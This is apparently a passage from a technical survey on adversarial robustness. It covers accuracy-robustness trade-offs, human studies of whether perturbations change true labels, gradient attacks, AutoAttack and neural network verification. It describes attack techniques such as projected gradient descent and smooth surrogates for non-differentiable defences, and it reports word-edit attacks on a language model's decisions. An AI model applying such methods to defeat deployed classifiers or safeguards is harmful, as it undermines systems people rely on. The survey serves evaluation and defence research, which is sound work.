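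A linear classifier that gets all the clean inputs right must have its boundary between $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The boundary then passes within 1 of $(0,1)$ and of at least one of the other two points, so an attacker can cause at least 70% error. A vertical boundary at $-1.5$ misclassifies the inputs at $(3,0)$ but withstands every attack on the others. Its error is 30% with or without an attack. Linear classifiers therefore have a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on this task, although the task does not require one of every classifier.

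Limited training data can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues found that, apart from a few noisy examples, the classes in four image datasets were far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at the usual attack radii. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice is not intrinsic. On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the ordinary way classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly, but none under attack. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, produced a network that classified 83.5% of clean test images correctly and 43.5% under attack. This second network's accuracy under attack was about 50 percentage points higher on training images than on test images, which suggests that it had learned to resist attacks mainly on images it had seen.

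They then added dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, to another robust training method. Accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on test images, and the gap between training and test images fell from 43 points to 26. Clean accuracy barely changed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to the problem of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data matters.

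These results are evidence against an unavoidable conflict on the benchmarks, but they don't show that better training would remove the whole gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. In their constructed task, the conflict persists even with infinite data. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this task overlap, and that the theorem requires an attack radius of at least $2\eta$, the distance between the two means of each weak feature.

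### Who decides the label of an altered input

The assumption concerns the true labels of perturbed inputs, which no dataset records. *RobustBlack* (2024) includes it in the definition of an attack by allowing only perturbations that preserve the true label. An experimenter who uses a ball of fixed radius must still show that every point in the ball has the same true label as the original input.

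The size of a perturbation may not be enough to determine whether it changes the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* uses a photograph of a rose hip as an example. Noise, motion blur and a change of saturation, each with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 240/255, leave it recognisable as a rose hip, but another change of the same size turns it into an image of a different class. Any $\ell_\infty$ ball around the photograph that is large enough to contain the harmless changes also contains the harmful one. A classifier that gave the original label throughout that ball would be wrong wherever the true label had changed.

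A person is the obvious judge of a photograph's true label. Diochnos and colleagues accept truth proximity when the people whose judgement defines the truth see the altered images as similar to the originals. But they also cite work on images altered to confuse people who have limited time to decide, and some of those people might reasonably answer "I do not know". The same perturbation could change the label a person gives at a glance but not the one they give after studying the image for a minute.

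Human judgement can also differ from the best prediction of the recorded labels. Suggala and colleagues note that if the reference classifier is not Bayes optimal, training for accuracy favours the Bayes rule, while training for robustness favours the reference. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness can then return even if no perturbation changes the reference's label. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something like this happens on real benchmarks, where models sometimes outperform people, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, a change that no person would notice could alter the most probable recorded label.

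### Labels that are partly random

When identical inputs can have different labels, no function $c$ is always right. Corrupted-instance risk does not need such a function, but error-region risk needs a substitute for $c$, such as the Bayes rule.

With that substitute, $\beta(\varepsilon)=0$ no longer makes the two risks equal. In the example by Suggala and colleagues with two squares of inputs, the recorded label disagrees with the Bayes rule 30% of the time, and no perturbation of size below 1 changes the Bayes rule's answer. Measured against itself, the Bayes rule has an error-region risk of 0, but its corrupted-instance risk is 0.30. In general, the two definitions can disagree about an input only if the Bayes rule changes within the ball or the recorded label differs from it. If $R^*$ is the lowest possible standard risk, then

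$$|R_{\mathrm{ER}}-R_{\mathrm{CI}}|\le\beta(\varepsilon)+R^*.$$

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied tasks where classes overlap but the truth-change rate $\beta(\varepsilon)$ can approach zero. The label depends on a few hidden variables, which also determine the input's $d$ features through a matrix $W$. The "boundary risk" of the Bayes rule is the probability that it classifies a clean input correctly but a perturbation can change its answer. Because the Bayes rule is right at least half the time at every input, its boundary risk is between $\beta(\varepsilon)/2$ and $\beta(\varepsilon)$.

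For two Gaussian classes and $\ell_2$ attacks, this risk provably vanishes as $d$ grows if $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}(W)$ tends to zero. Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the least amount by which $W$ stretches a change in the hidden variables. When the ratio is small, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a tiny change in those variables, which rarely crosses the boundary between the classes. The trade-off disappears in the limit, although there is still a classifier whose adversarial risk stays above its standard risk by a constant.

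Zhang and Evans keep a single function $c$ but add information about how people disagree over each image's label. They define an image's label uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who choose the assigned label, plus the largest share who choose any other label. If 70% of people see a cat and 20% a dog, the uncertainty is 0.5 when the assigned label is "cat" and 1.5 when it is "dog". Label uncertainty describes the unaltered image, so it does not measure $\beta(\varepsilon)$. But when people disagree about an image, a small change may be enough to alter its majority label.

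### Labels where no data occur

A perturbation ball may consist mostly of inputs that the data distribution never produces, and the data do not determine the labels of those inputs. Suggala and colleagues consider inputs that vary in only $k$ of $d$ coordinates. Any two linear classifiers with the same weights on those $k$ coordinates agree on all the data, even if their other weights differ. Gradient descent from a random start finds a classifier that is Bayes optimal on clean inputs. However, that classifier's adversarial risk is at least 0.95 when the true labels are defined by a classifier with no weight on the other coordinates.

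Which classifier has the errors here depends on which function is taken as the truth. Error-region risk depends only on where the classifier and the truth disagree, so swapping the two leaves it unchanged. If the function found by gradient descent were the truth, the classifier that ignores the unused coordinates would have errors near almost every input.

One response is to exclude such points. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* does not count a perturbation as adversarial if it leaves the input domain. The separation result then changes, because the midpoint between two inputs may lie outside the domain. Suppose the domain on the line excludes the interval between 0.47 and 0.53, and the label switches across that gap. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, no allowed perturbation crosses the gap, so the ground truth is robust even though the classes are only 0.06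 apart. An experiment whose attack is not restricted in the same way will measure a different risk.

Some theorems, such as concentration bounds, give a lower bound on error-region risk that holds for every ground truth. If the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the same bound applies to corrupted-instance risk, even if we don't know the true label of any altered input. Standard risk and corrupted-instance risk depend only on the labels of inputs that occur, so neither changes if we replace $c$ with the function that gives every point the label of its nearest class. Under this new ground truth, perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ never change the label of an input that occurs. The classifier's corrupted-instance risk therefore equals its error-region risk against the new function, to which the lower bound applies.

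## Evidence on whether small perturbations change the true label

Researchers have looked for evidence about the truth-change rate $\beta(\varepsilon)$ by measuring distances between images of different classes and by asking people to label altered images and texts.

### Label changes within reach and label changes an attack finds

Labelling the output of an attack $A$ shows how often that attack lands on a point with a different true label. This landing rate cannot exceed the truth-change rate:

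$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[c(A(x,y))\neq c(x)\big]\ \le\ \beta(\varepsilon).$$

The landing rate can be far lower than $\beta$, because an ordinary attack searches for points where the classifier contradicts the original label, whether or not the true label has changed. In the example on the line, with inputs from 0 to 1, suppose the classifier always answers 0. No perturbation changes its answer, so an attack that moves inputs only when this helps has a landing rate of 0, even though $\beta(0.05)$ is 0.10. Against the perfect classifier, every successful attack lands on a label change, and an optimal attack has a landing rate of 0.10.

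The truth-change rate limits the gap between the two theoretical risks. The landing rate helps show how many of the errors counted in an experiment may be correct answers.

### Distances between classes

Robust ground truth requires inputs of different classes to be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Yang and colleagues checked this in four image datasets by measuring the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses some of the ImageNet classes.

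| Dataset | Attack radius $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training pairs excludes three of 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

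Every distance in the table exceeds $2\varepsilon$, but experimenters often attack MNIST at larger radii. The closest two training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, which exceeds $2\varepsilon$ at a radius of 0.3 (0.6) but not at 0.4 (0.8).

Yang and colleagues caution that they measured samples, and that the underlying distribution may contain images of different classes that are closer together but too rare to appear in a test set. Sampled inputs can also be far apart just because there are so many possible inputs. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits and the true label is the first bit. In a sample of 60,000 strings, every pair will almost certainly differ in more than 4,500 positions. But flipping the first bit of any string changes its label, so the truth-change rate is 1 at a radius of one flip.

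Even if the classes are separated, the distances don't show how a person would label the images between them. Somewhere on the way from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog, a person stops seeing a cat, and this could happen within 8/255 of the first photograph. A large $\ell_\infty$ distance is also easy to produce, since a difference of 54 steps in a single colour value is enough to put two CIFAR-10 images 0.212 apart.

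Later measurements have the same limits. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet are typically a non-zero distance apart, and that only 4 of 40,000 training images were duplicates with different labels. But a non-zero distance may be less than $2\varepsilon$, and these distances are between features computed by neural networks, so they cannot be compared with a radius in colour values.

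### People's labels for altered digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for perturbations that change the true label without using a classifier. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program slightly shifted and rotated training digits of other classes, picked the one closest to the test digit, and used the difference between the two to build a perturbation. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on perturbation size.

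Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

| Allowed change | Method | Digits | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 0% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | Program | 100 | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | Program | 100 | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | By hand | 50 | 26% |
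| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | Program | 100 | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | By hand | 50 | 88% |

When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, its successful perturbations changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels.

Apart from sampling error, each percentage is a lower bound on the truth-change rate. The difference between 37% and 88% at the same radius shows how much the search method matters. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, so its 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 94%. The results at 0.3, the radius that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for their MNIST comparison, are also far from zero, so small perturbations do not always preserve the label at that radius.

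The assumption has to fail at a radius of 0.5, because a uniformly grey image, with every value at 0.5, is in the ball around every digit. That image can have only one true label, so the true label can be constant within the balls around digits of at most one class.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared classifiers' answers with people's new labels on only the digits whose label had changed. At a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of these digits, and a network trained to resist attacks at that radius gave it for none. At 0.4, the ordinary network gave the new label for 51%, and Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that radius, gave it for 8%.

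They also tested a classifier that provably gives the recorded label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any perturbation of size up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered at that size, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

The classifier's corrupted-instance risk on the test set is guaranteed to be at most 0.13. If human labels define the truth, the hand-altered digits imply that its error-region risk is at least about 0.88. The label term is therefore at least about +0.75. An ordinary attack experiment could not detect this because it uses the original labels.

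Training against larger perturbations made networks agree less with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less than an ordinary network did. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced this drop in agreement, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

A classifier can miss changes in the true label and still score well when the dataset contains few inputs on which this causes errors. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed task in which the true label is the sign of one feature, which equals $1/2$ or $-1/2$. A second feature equals $1$ or $-1$ and almost always matches the label in the dataset, though not in general.

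A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands perturbations of size 0.99 on nearly all the data. But at that size an adversary can reverse the first feature of any input without reversing the second, so the classifier's error-region risk is 1. Most pairs of inputs from different classes differ by 2 in the second feature, which is more than $2\times 0.99$, so measuring the distances between classes would give little indication of this risk.

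### Attacked photographs

Photographs at the usual radius of 8/255 are a harder case, since the permitted changes are much smaller. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that it misclassified under attack, and later the clean versions, rating their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

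On average, the three people correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images they were asked to label, and GPT-4 about 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. They were not asked to label the other 7,371 attacked images. If they had labeled all of those correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the images the classifier got wrong and 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most labellers chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

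These figures suggest a landing rate of about 2.8% if the altered image must clearly show a different class, or 7.3% if it only has to stop showing the original one. Some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack, since the classifier was wrong about 632 of the 2,629 without any perturbation. But AutoAttack looks for classifier errors, and nobody searched the remaining balls for label changes, so the truth-change rate at 8/255 could be much higher than the landing rate.

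The study's results limit how far label changes could put error-region risk below the measured adversarial error of 26.3%. For 1,902 test images (19.0%), the attack found a valid image that the classifier got wrong. If the labellers' judgements are right, these are errors under either definition, so the error-region risk on this test set is at least 19.0%, which is 7.3 percentage points below the measured error. The study gives no comparable limit on how far error-region risk could exceed the measured error.

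Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This would raise the classifier's accuracy under attack to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. It would also remove test images for which the ball might contain some other, valid error.

### A ceiling near 90%

The same researchers estimated how accurate ever larger classifiers could become under attack. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the formula

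$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. Only $E$ remains when both are unlimited. For synthetic data as good as real data, they estimated $E=0.48$, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. A second formula gave $E=0.52$, or about 87% by the same conversion. Matching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

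Bartoldson and colleagues note that the 90% ceiling is close to people's 90.46%, and conclude that perfect robustness is impossible with the present form of attack. The agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the ceiling is extrapolated from much less accurate networks and $E$ also includes any limits of the architecture and training method.

CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 16/255 apart, so a function that gives each point the label of its nearest class would score 100% under attack, although people would disagree with its labels for the invalid images. The label changes therefore limit the score of classifiers that label images as people do, but not the score of every classifier.

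### How the attacked model affects the landing rate

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered ImageNet photographs to 119 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ size of up to 30, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in the same measure.

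At size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class when the search attacked a network trained to resist perturbations, but their answers barely changed when it attacked an ordinary network. The photographs and the radius were the same in both cases, so the truth-change rate was also the same and only the landing rate differed. Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on how common such label changes are. But a size of 30 is ten times the radius at which they trained the robust network, so the result does not establish how common label changes are at benchmark radii.

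Attacks on ordinary networks affect people slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of one photograph. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 2/255 to 16/255, people chose the version that the networks favoured, but only a few percentage points more often than chance. At 32/255, people telling cats from dogs without a time limit were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbations were upside down.

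These results suggest that label changes will make up more of the measured error as classifiers improve. A pattern that people ignore can be enough to make a fragile network misclassify an image, but an attack on a robust network may have to change what the image shows.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two examples at 8/255 from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. When a lecture audience saw the attacked images and a short list of classes, most people identified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two selected images are not enough to estimate how often this happens, and the short list may have influenced the answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reports that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell almost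 to chance when the experiments controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the available answers.

Using a robust classifier instead of people to judge labels would cost less, but its class boundaries may differ from theirs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On the images where it disagreed with another classifier, each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. These images were not small perturbations of photographs, so the experiment does not estimate $\beta(\varepsilon)$.

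### Text and graphs

If the perturbation ball contains every text that differs from the original by a few words, the truth-change rate for short film reviews must be close to 1, because a single word can reverse the meaning. Text attacks therefore usually use edits meant to preserve the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. The truth-change rate then depends on how often those edits fail to preserve it.

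Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine word-replacement attacks on film and service reviews. All the altered texts had fooled a classifier. The 378 participants gave the recorded label, positive or negative, to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. For two attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. For four others it was between 84% and 88%, not significantly different from the figure for the originals.

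People gave 28% of the altered texts a different label, but some of this is ordinary disagreement, which also affected 11% of the originals. If people misread altered texts as often as originals, and every altered text is still either positive or negative, a change in the true label of 22% of the altered texts would explain the 28%.

Other studies give very different rates:

- *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) took the majority answer of five people for each of 100 attacked film reviews. Accuracy was only 2% lower than on the originals.
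- *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports that volunteers' labels matched the recorded ones for 77% of attacked news items and 84% of attacked sentence pairs, with 200 examples of each.
- *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that two attacks on financial news preserved the label in only 59% and 50% of cases.

The 2024 paper points out that these rates depend on the instructions, the strictness of the labellers and the dataset, and that no standard method exists. All these rates also describe the texts that an attack produced, and provide little information about the other texts it could have produced.

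In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much label changes can inflate a reported attack success rate. They edited the text inputs of Jev, a model that chooses among options such as which tool to use or whether a message is spam. At least one edit produced a wrong answer for 69.7% of the inputs Jev had originally got right. When the successful edit also had to pass a check that the true label had not changed, the rate fell to 36.6%. The same edits on five other models had success rates of 38.9% to 51.9% without the check and 12.5% to 22.5% with it.

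The labellers in this check were two other language models, and an edit passed only if both gave the original answer to the edited text. An edit could therefore fail because one model answered wrongly, even if a person would have seen no change in the right answer. These drops may therefore overstate the number of label changes.

For graphs, such as networks of linked documents, people often can't judge the true label by looking. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses a reference classifier to decide when a change to the graph has altered the true label. It calls a model "over-robust" if its answer stays the same after such a change, as the certified digit classifier's did. The estimated truth-change rate depends on how well the reference classifier matches the true labels.

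## How far real attacks and finite test sets fall from the optimum

An optimal attack exists for any finite test set, but the attacks that experimenters run on neural networks can miss errors. Every error they find is real, so apart from sampling error, the measured adversarial error is a lower bound on corrupted-instance risk. An upper bound requires certificates, which are proofs that the classifier gives the recorded label at every point of a ball.

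### An interval around the exact error

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs, one input at a time. On a given test set, let $\hat M$ be the measured adversarial error, $\hat R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ the exact share of inputs with an error in the ball, and $\hat U$ the share that the verifier cannot certify. Then

$$\hat M\ \le\ \hat R_{\mathrm{CI}}\ \le\ \hat U.$$

The width of this interval is the share of inputs for which the attack found no error and the verifier found no proof of robustness. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example with an MNIST classifier that could be robust on at most 48% of inputs. A slow verifier certified 22%, and running a faster one first raised this to 36%, because the slow one often failed to reach an answer. The exact error was therefore between 52% and 64%, while the slow verifier alone would have given an upper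 bound of 78%.

A verifier can fail on a robust input because it works with a simplified version of the network, one that allows every output the real network can produce and some that it cannot. Suppose the input is $x=0$, the radius is 1, and the classifier is right whenever the score

$$s(x)=\max(x+1,0)-\max(x,0)+0.5$$

is positive. The lowest score in the ball is 0.5, at $x=-1$, so the input is robust. A quick verifier might bound each term separately. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives a lowest score of $0-1+0.5=-0.5$. The network never produces that score, because the first term is 0 only at $x=-1$ and the second is 1 only at $x=1$. The bound is valid but too loose to certify the input.

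Splitting the ball at $x=0$ solves the problem. On the left half the second term is always 0, so the score is at least 0.5. On the right half the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5.

A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists, so with unlimited time it gives the exact error. An incomplete verifier stops at a bound and leaves some inputs undecided. The function $\max(z,0)$ in the example is the ReLU, a standard building block of image classifiers. Each ReLU either outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which of these every ReLU does, the network is linear and easy to bound. The number of combinations can double with each ReLU, so complete verification can take time exponential in the number of ReLUs.

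Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reduced this computation by identifying the ReLUs that cannot change state anywhere in the ball. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, this left an average of 121 undecided per image. They assigned each of these a 0-or-1 variable and solved the problem with a standard optimisation program, which took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

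Certificates use the recorded label, so they bound corrupted-instance risk, but they bound error-region risk only if the ground truth is robust. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified digit classifier with a corrupted-instance risk of at most 13%, and it disagreed with people on most of the hand-altered digits.

### How gradient attacks search for the worst point

The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. Projected gradient descent therefore climbs a smoother loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, each step updates the perturbation $\delta$ by

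$$\delta_{t+1}=P\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x+\delta_t,y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $P$ moves the perturbation back into the ball if it has left.

The search can stop at a local maximum where the classifier is still right. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes another way it can get stuck. With a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever. Often each step leaves the ball, the projection moves the point back to the surface, and the search alternates between two points. Stopping as soon as a point recurred gave exactly the same accuracies with up to 96% fewer steps.

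When an attack loop finds no error, one search from one starting point has failed. A search from another point may still find an error, so evaluators often restart the attack from random points in the ball.

The number of steps also matters. Doldo and colleagues found that successful searches usually needed only two or three steps, but that some images can require thousands. They used up to 1,000 steps per image and compared their accuracies with those RobustBench lists under AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks. The two were within 1 percentage point for all but one of the ImageNet classifiers, within 3 points on CIFAR-10, and within 7 points on CIFAR-100. For example, one CIFAR-10 classifier had 62.01% accuracy under their attack and 59.53% under AutoAttack.

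Gradients can also be uninformative. If a network rounds its input to a few levels, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero even when a slightly larger change would cause an error. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth function when computing gradients, then test the resulting image on the real network.

AutoAttack guards against such failures by combining attacks with different weaknesses. Its versions of projected gradient descent, called APGD, adjust their step size during the search, and its Square Attack does not need gradients.

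No single attack is strongest on every network. With 500 steps, Doldo and colleagues measured 45.0% accuracy on one CIFAR-100 network under fixed-step search and 56.5% under APGD. An experimenter who used only APGD would have measured an error 11.5 points lower than with fixed-step search. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD was the stronger attack, with 58.4% accuracy compared with 59.6% under fixed-step search.

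### How much evaluations have missed

Croce and colleagues report that, in a large re-evaluation, almost every defence had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than its published figure. The drops already described range from 20.4 percentage points for the randomised ensemble (61.1% to 40.7%) to 75 points for the ImageNet defence (75% to 0%).

AutoAttack can miss errors. MeanSparse is a step added to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Adding it to the CIFAR-10 classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest CIFAR-10 figure at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 in Bunzel's compilation. But an attack that used a smooth replacement for the added step to compute gradients reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, according to RobustBench. The AutoAttack error of 24.72% was therefore at least 2.18 points too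 low, and the classifier without MeanSparse now leads.

| Leaderboard ($\ell_\infty$, 8/255) | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, first | WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
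| CIFAR-100, second | The same kind of network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The CIFAR-100 figures, also from RobustBench, show the same reversal. Each "best known" accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a future attack could lower it again.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares each attack with the best result from all the attacks it has tested. For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy under each attack as the radius grows, and takes the lowest accuracy at each radius as the reference curve. An attack's "optimality" depends on the area between its curve and the reference, and is 100% if the two coincide.

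Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so an attack's name is not enough to establish its strength. An attack with an optimality of 100% could still fall short of the theoretical optimum, because the reference curve leaves out any error that all the tested attacks miss.

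If the loss levels off during an attack, the search may still have failed, because the loss also levels off when a search is stuck in a loop or at a local maximum. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the loss at each step of 20-step attacks on three versions of a small network that classifies images of clothing. The average loss levelled off before the last step, which Durgule took as a sign that 20 steps were enough to approximate convergence.

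Durgule also found that two networks trained against attacks had similar loss curves under attacks at radius 0.1, with final values of 0.39 and 0.44. Their accuracies at that radius were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule, however, compared the curves with accuracies under attacks at radius 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%. The experiment had no exact errors for comparison, so it cannot show how many errors the attacks missed.

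### Exact errors from complete verifiers

Tjeng and colleagues measured the shortfall directly. For several small MNIST networks, their verifier either found a perturbation that caused an error or proved that none existed for each of the 10,000 test images. The table compares the resulting exact error rates with those from projected gradient descent and with the best upper bounds from earlier verifiers. Each row is a different network, trained to resist attacks at the radius shown.

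| Radius | Clean error | Gradient attack | Exact error | Earlier upper bound | Share of errors the attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 6% |
| 0.1 (fully connected) | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 20% |

At radius 0.1 the attack shortfall was 0.27 points for the first network, but at radius 0.4 it was 9.76 points, or 976 images. In every row, the earlier upper bounds were further from the exact error than the attack's estimate was. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack was far more likely to miss when the nearest error was almost at the edge of the ball. These networks are small and the attack was a single method from 2017, so the percentages do not transfer to AutoAttack on a modern network.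 Still, a standard attack can miss a fifth of the errors even on a network simple enough to verify completely.

These exact values are still corrupted-instance errors, so at radii of 0.3 and 0.4, some of the counted errors may be digits whose true label has changed.

Verification was also nearly complete at radius 8/255 for a larger CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. The gradient attack gave an error of 76.52%, and the verifier placed the exact error between 77.29% and 77.60%. An MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs was much harder to verify, because about 298 of them could change state within a typical ball. At radius 0.1, the gradient attack gave an error of 11.51%, and the verifier could only place the exact error between 14.36% and 30.81%.

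Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their programs in an annual competition. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with repeated splitting, won in both 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition scores are not estimates of adversarial error, because the organisers of individual tests often choose inputs for their difficulty. The organisers of one test, for example, left out images that a gradient attack could break or a simple verifier could certify.

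The 2026 report also gives results for complete test sets. In one test, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The share of images without a certificate is the upper bound on the exact error, and subtracting the share that timed out gives the lower bound.

| Data and radius | Network | Clean error | Ran out of time | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
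| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 16.46% | 6.58% | 27.38–33.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 14.63% | 14.33% | 25.39–39.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 42.81% | 1.34% | 63.17–64.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 42.26% | 1.32% | 64.08–65.40% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 58.79% | 2.36% | 69.83–72.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 58.11% | 4.01% | 67.64–71.65% |

The intervals overlap within each pair, so the results do not show whether the standard or the wide network has the lower exact error. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, both networks have more than twice the measured adversarial error of the leaderboard's best classifier. They were trained to make certificates easier to find, and they misclassify over 42% of clean images. Evaluators therefore have narrow intervals for some weak classifiers but only lower bounds for most of the strongest ones.

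A certificate can also be wrong, because the program that produces it can make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list eight programs with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in 2026. The competition's winner had one, and an early-stage program had 955. One of the tests, SoundnessBench, uses networks with errors that gradient attacks rarely find, so the organisers can catch a verifier that wrongly reports a proof that there are none.

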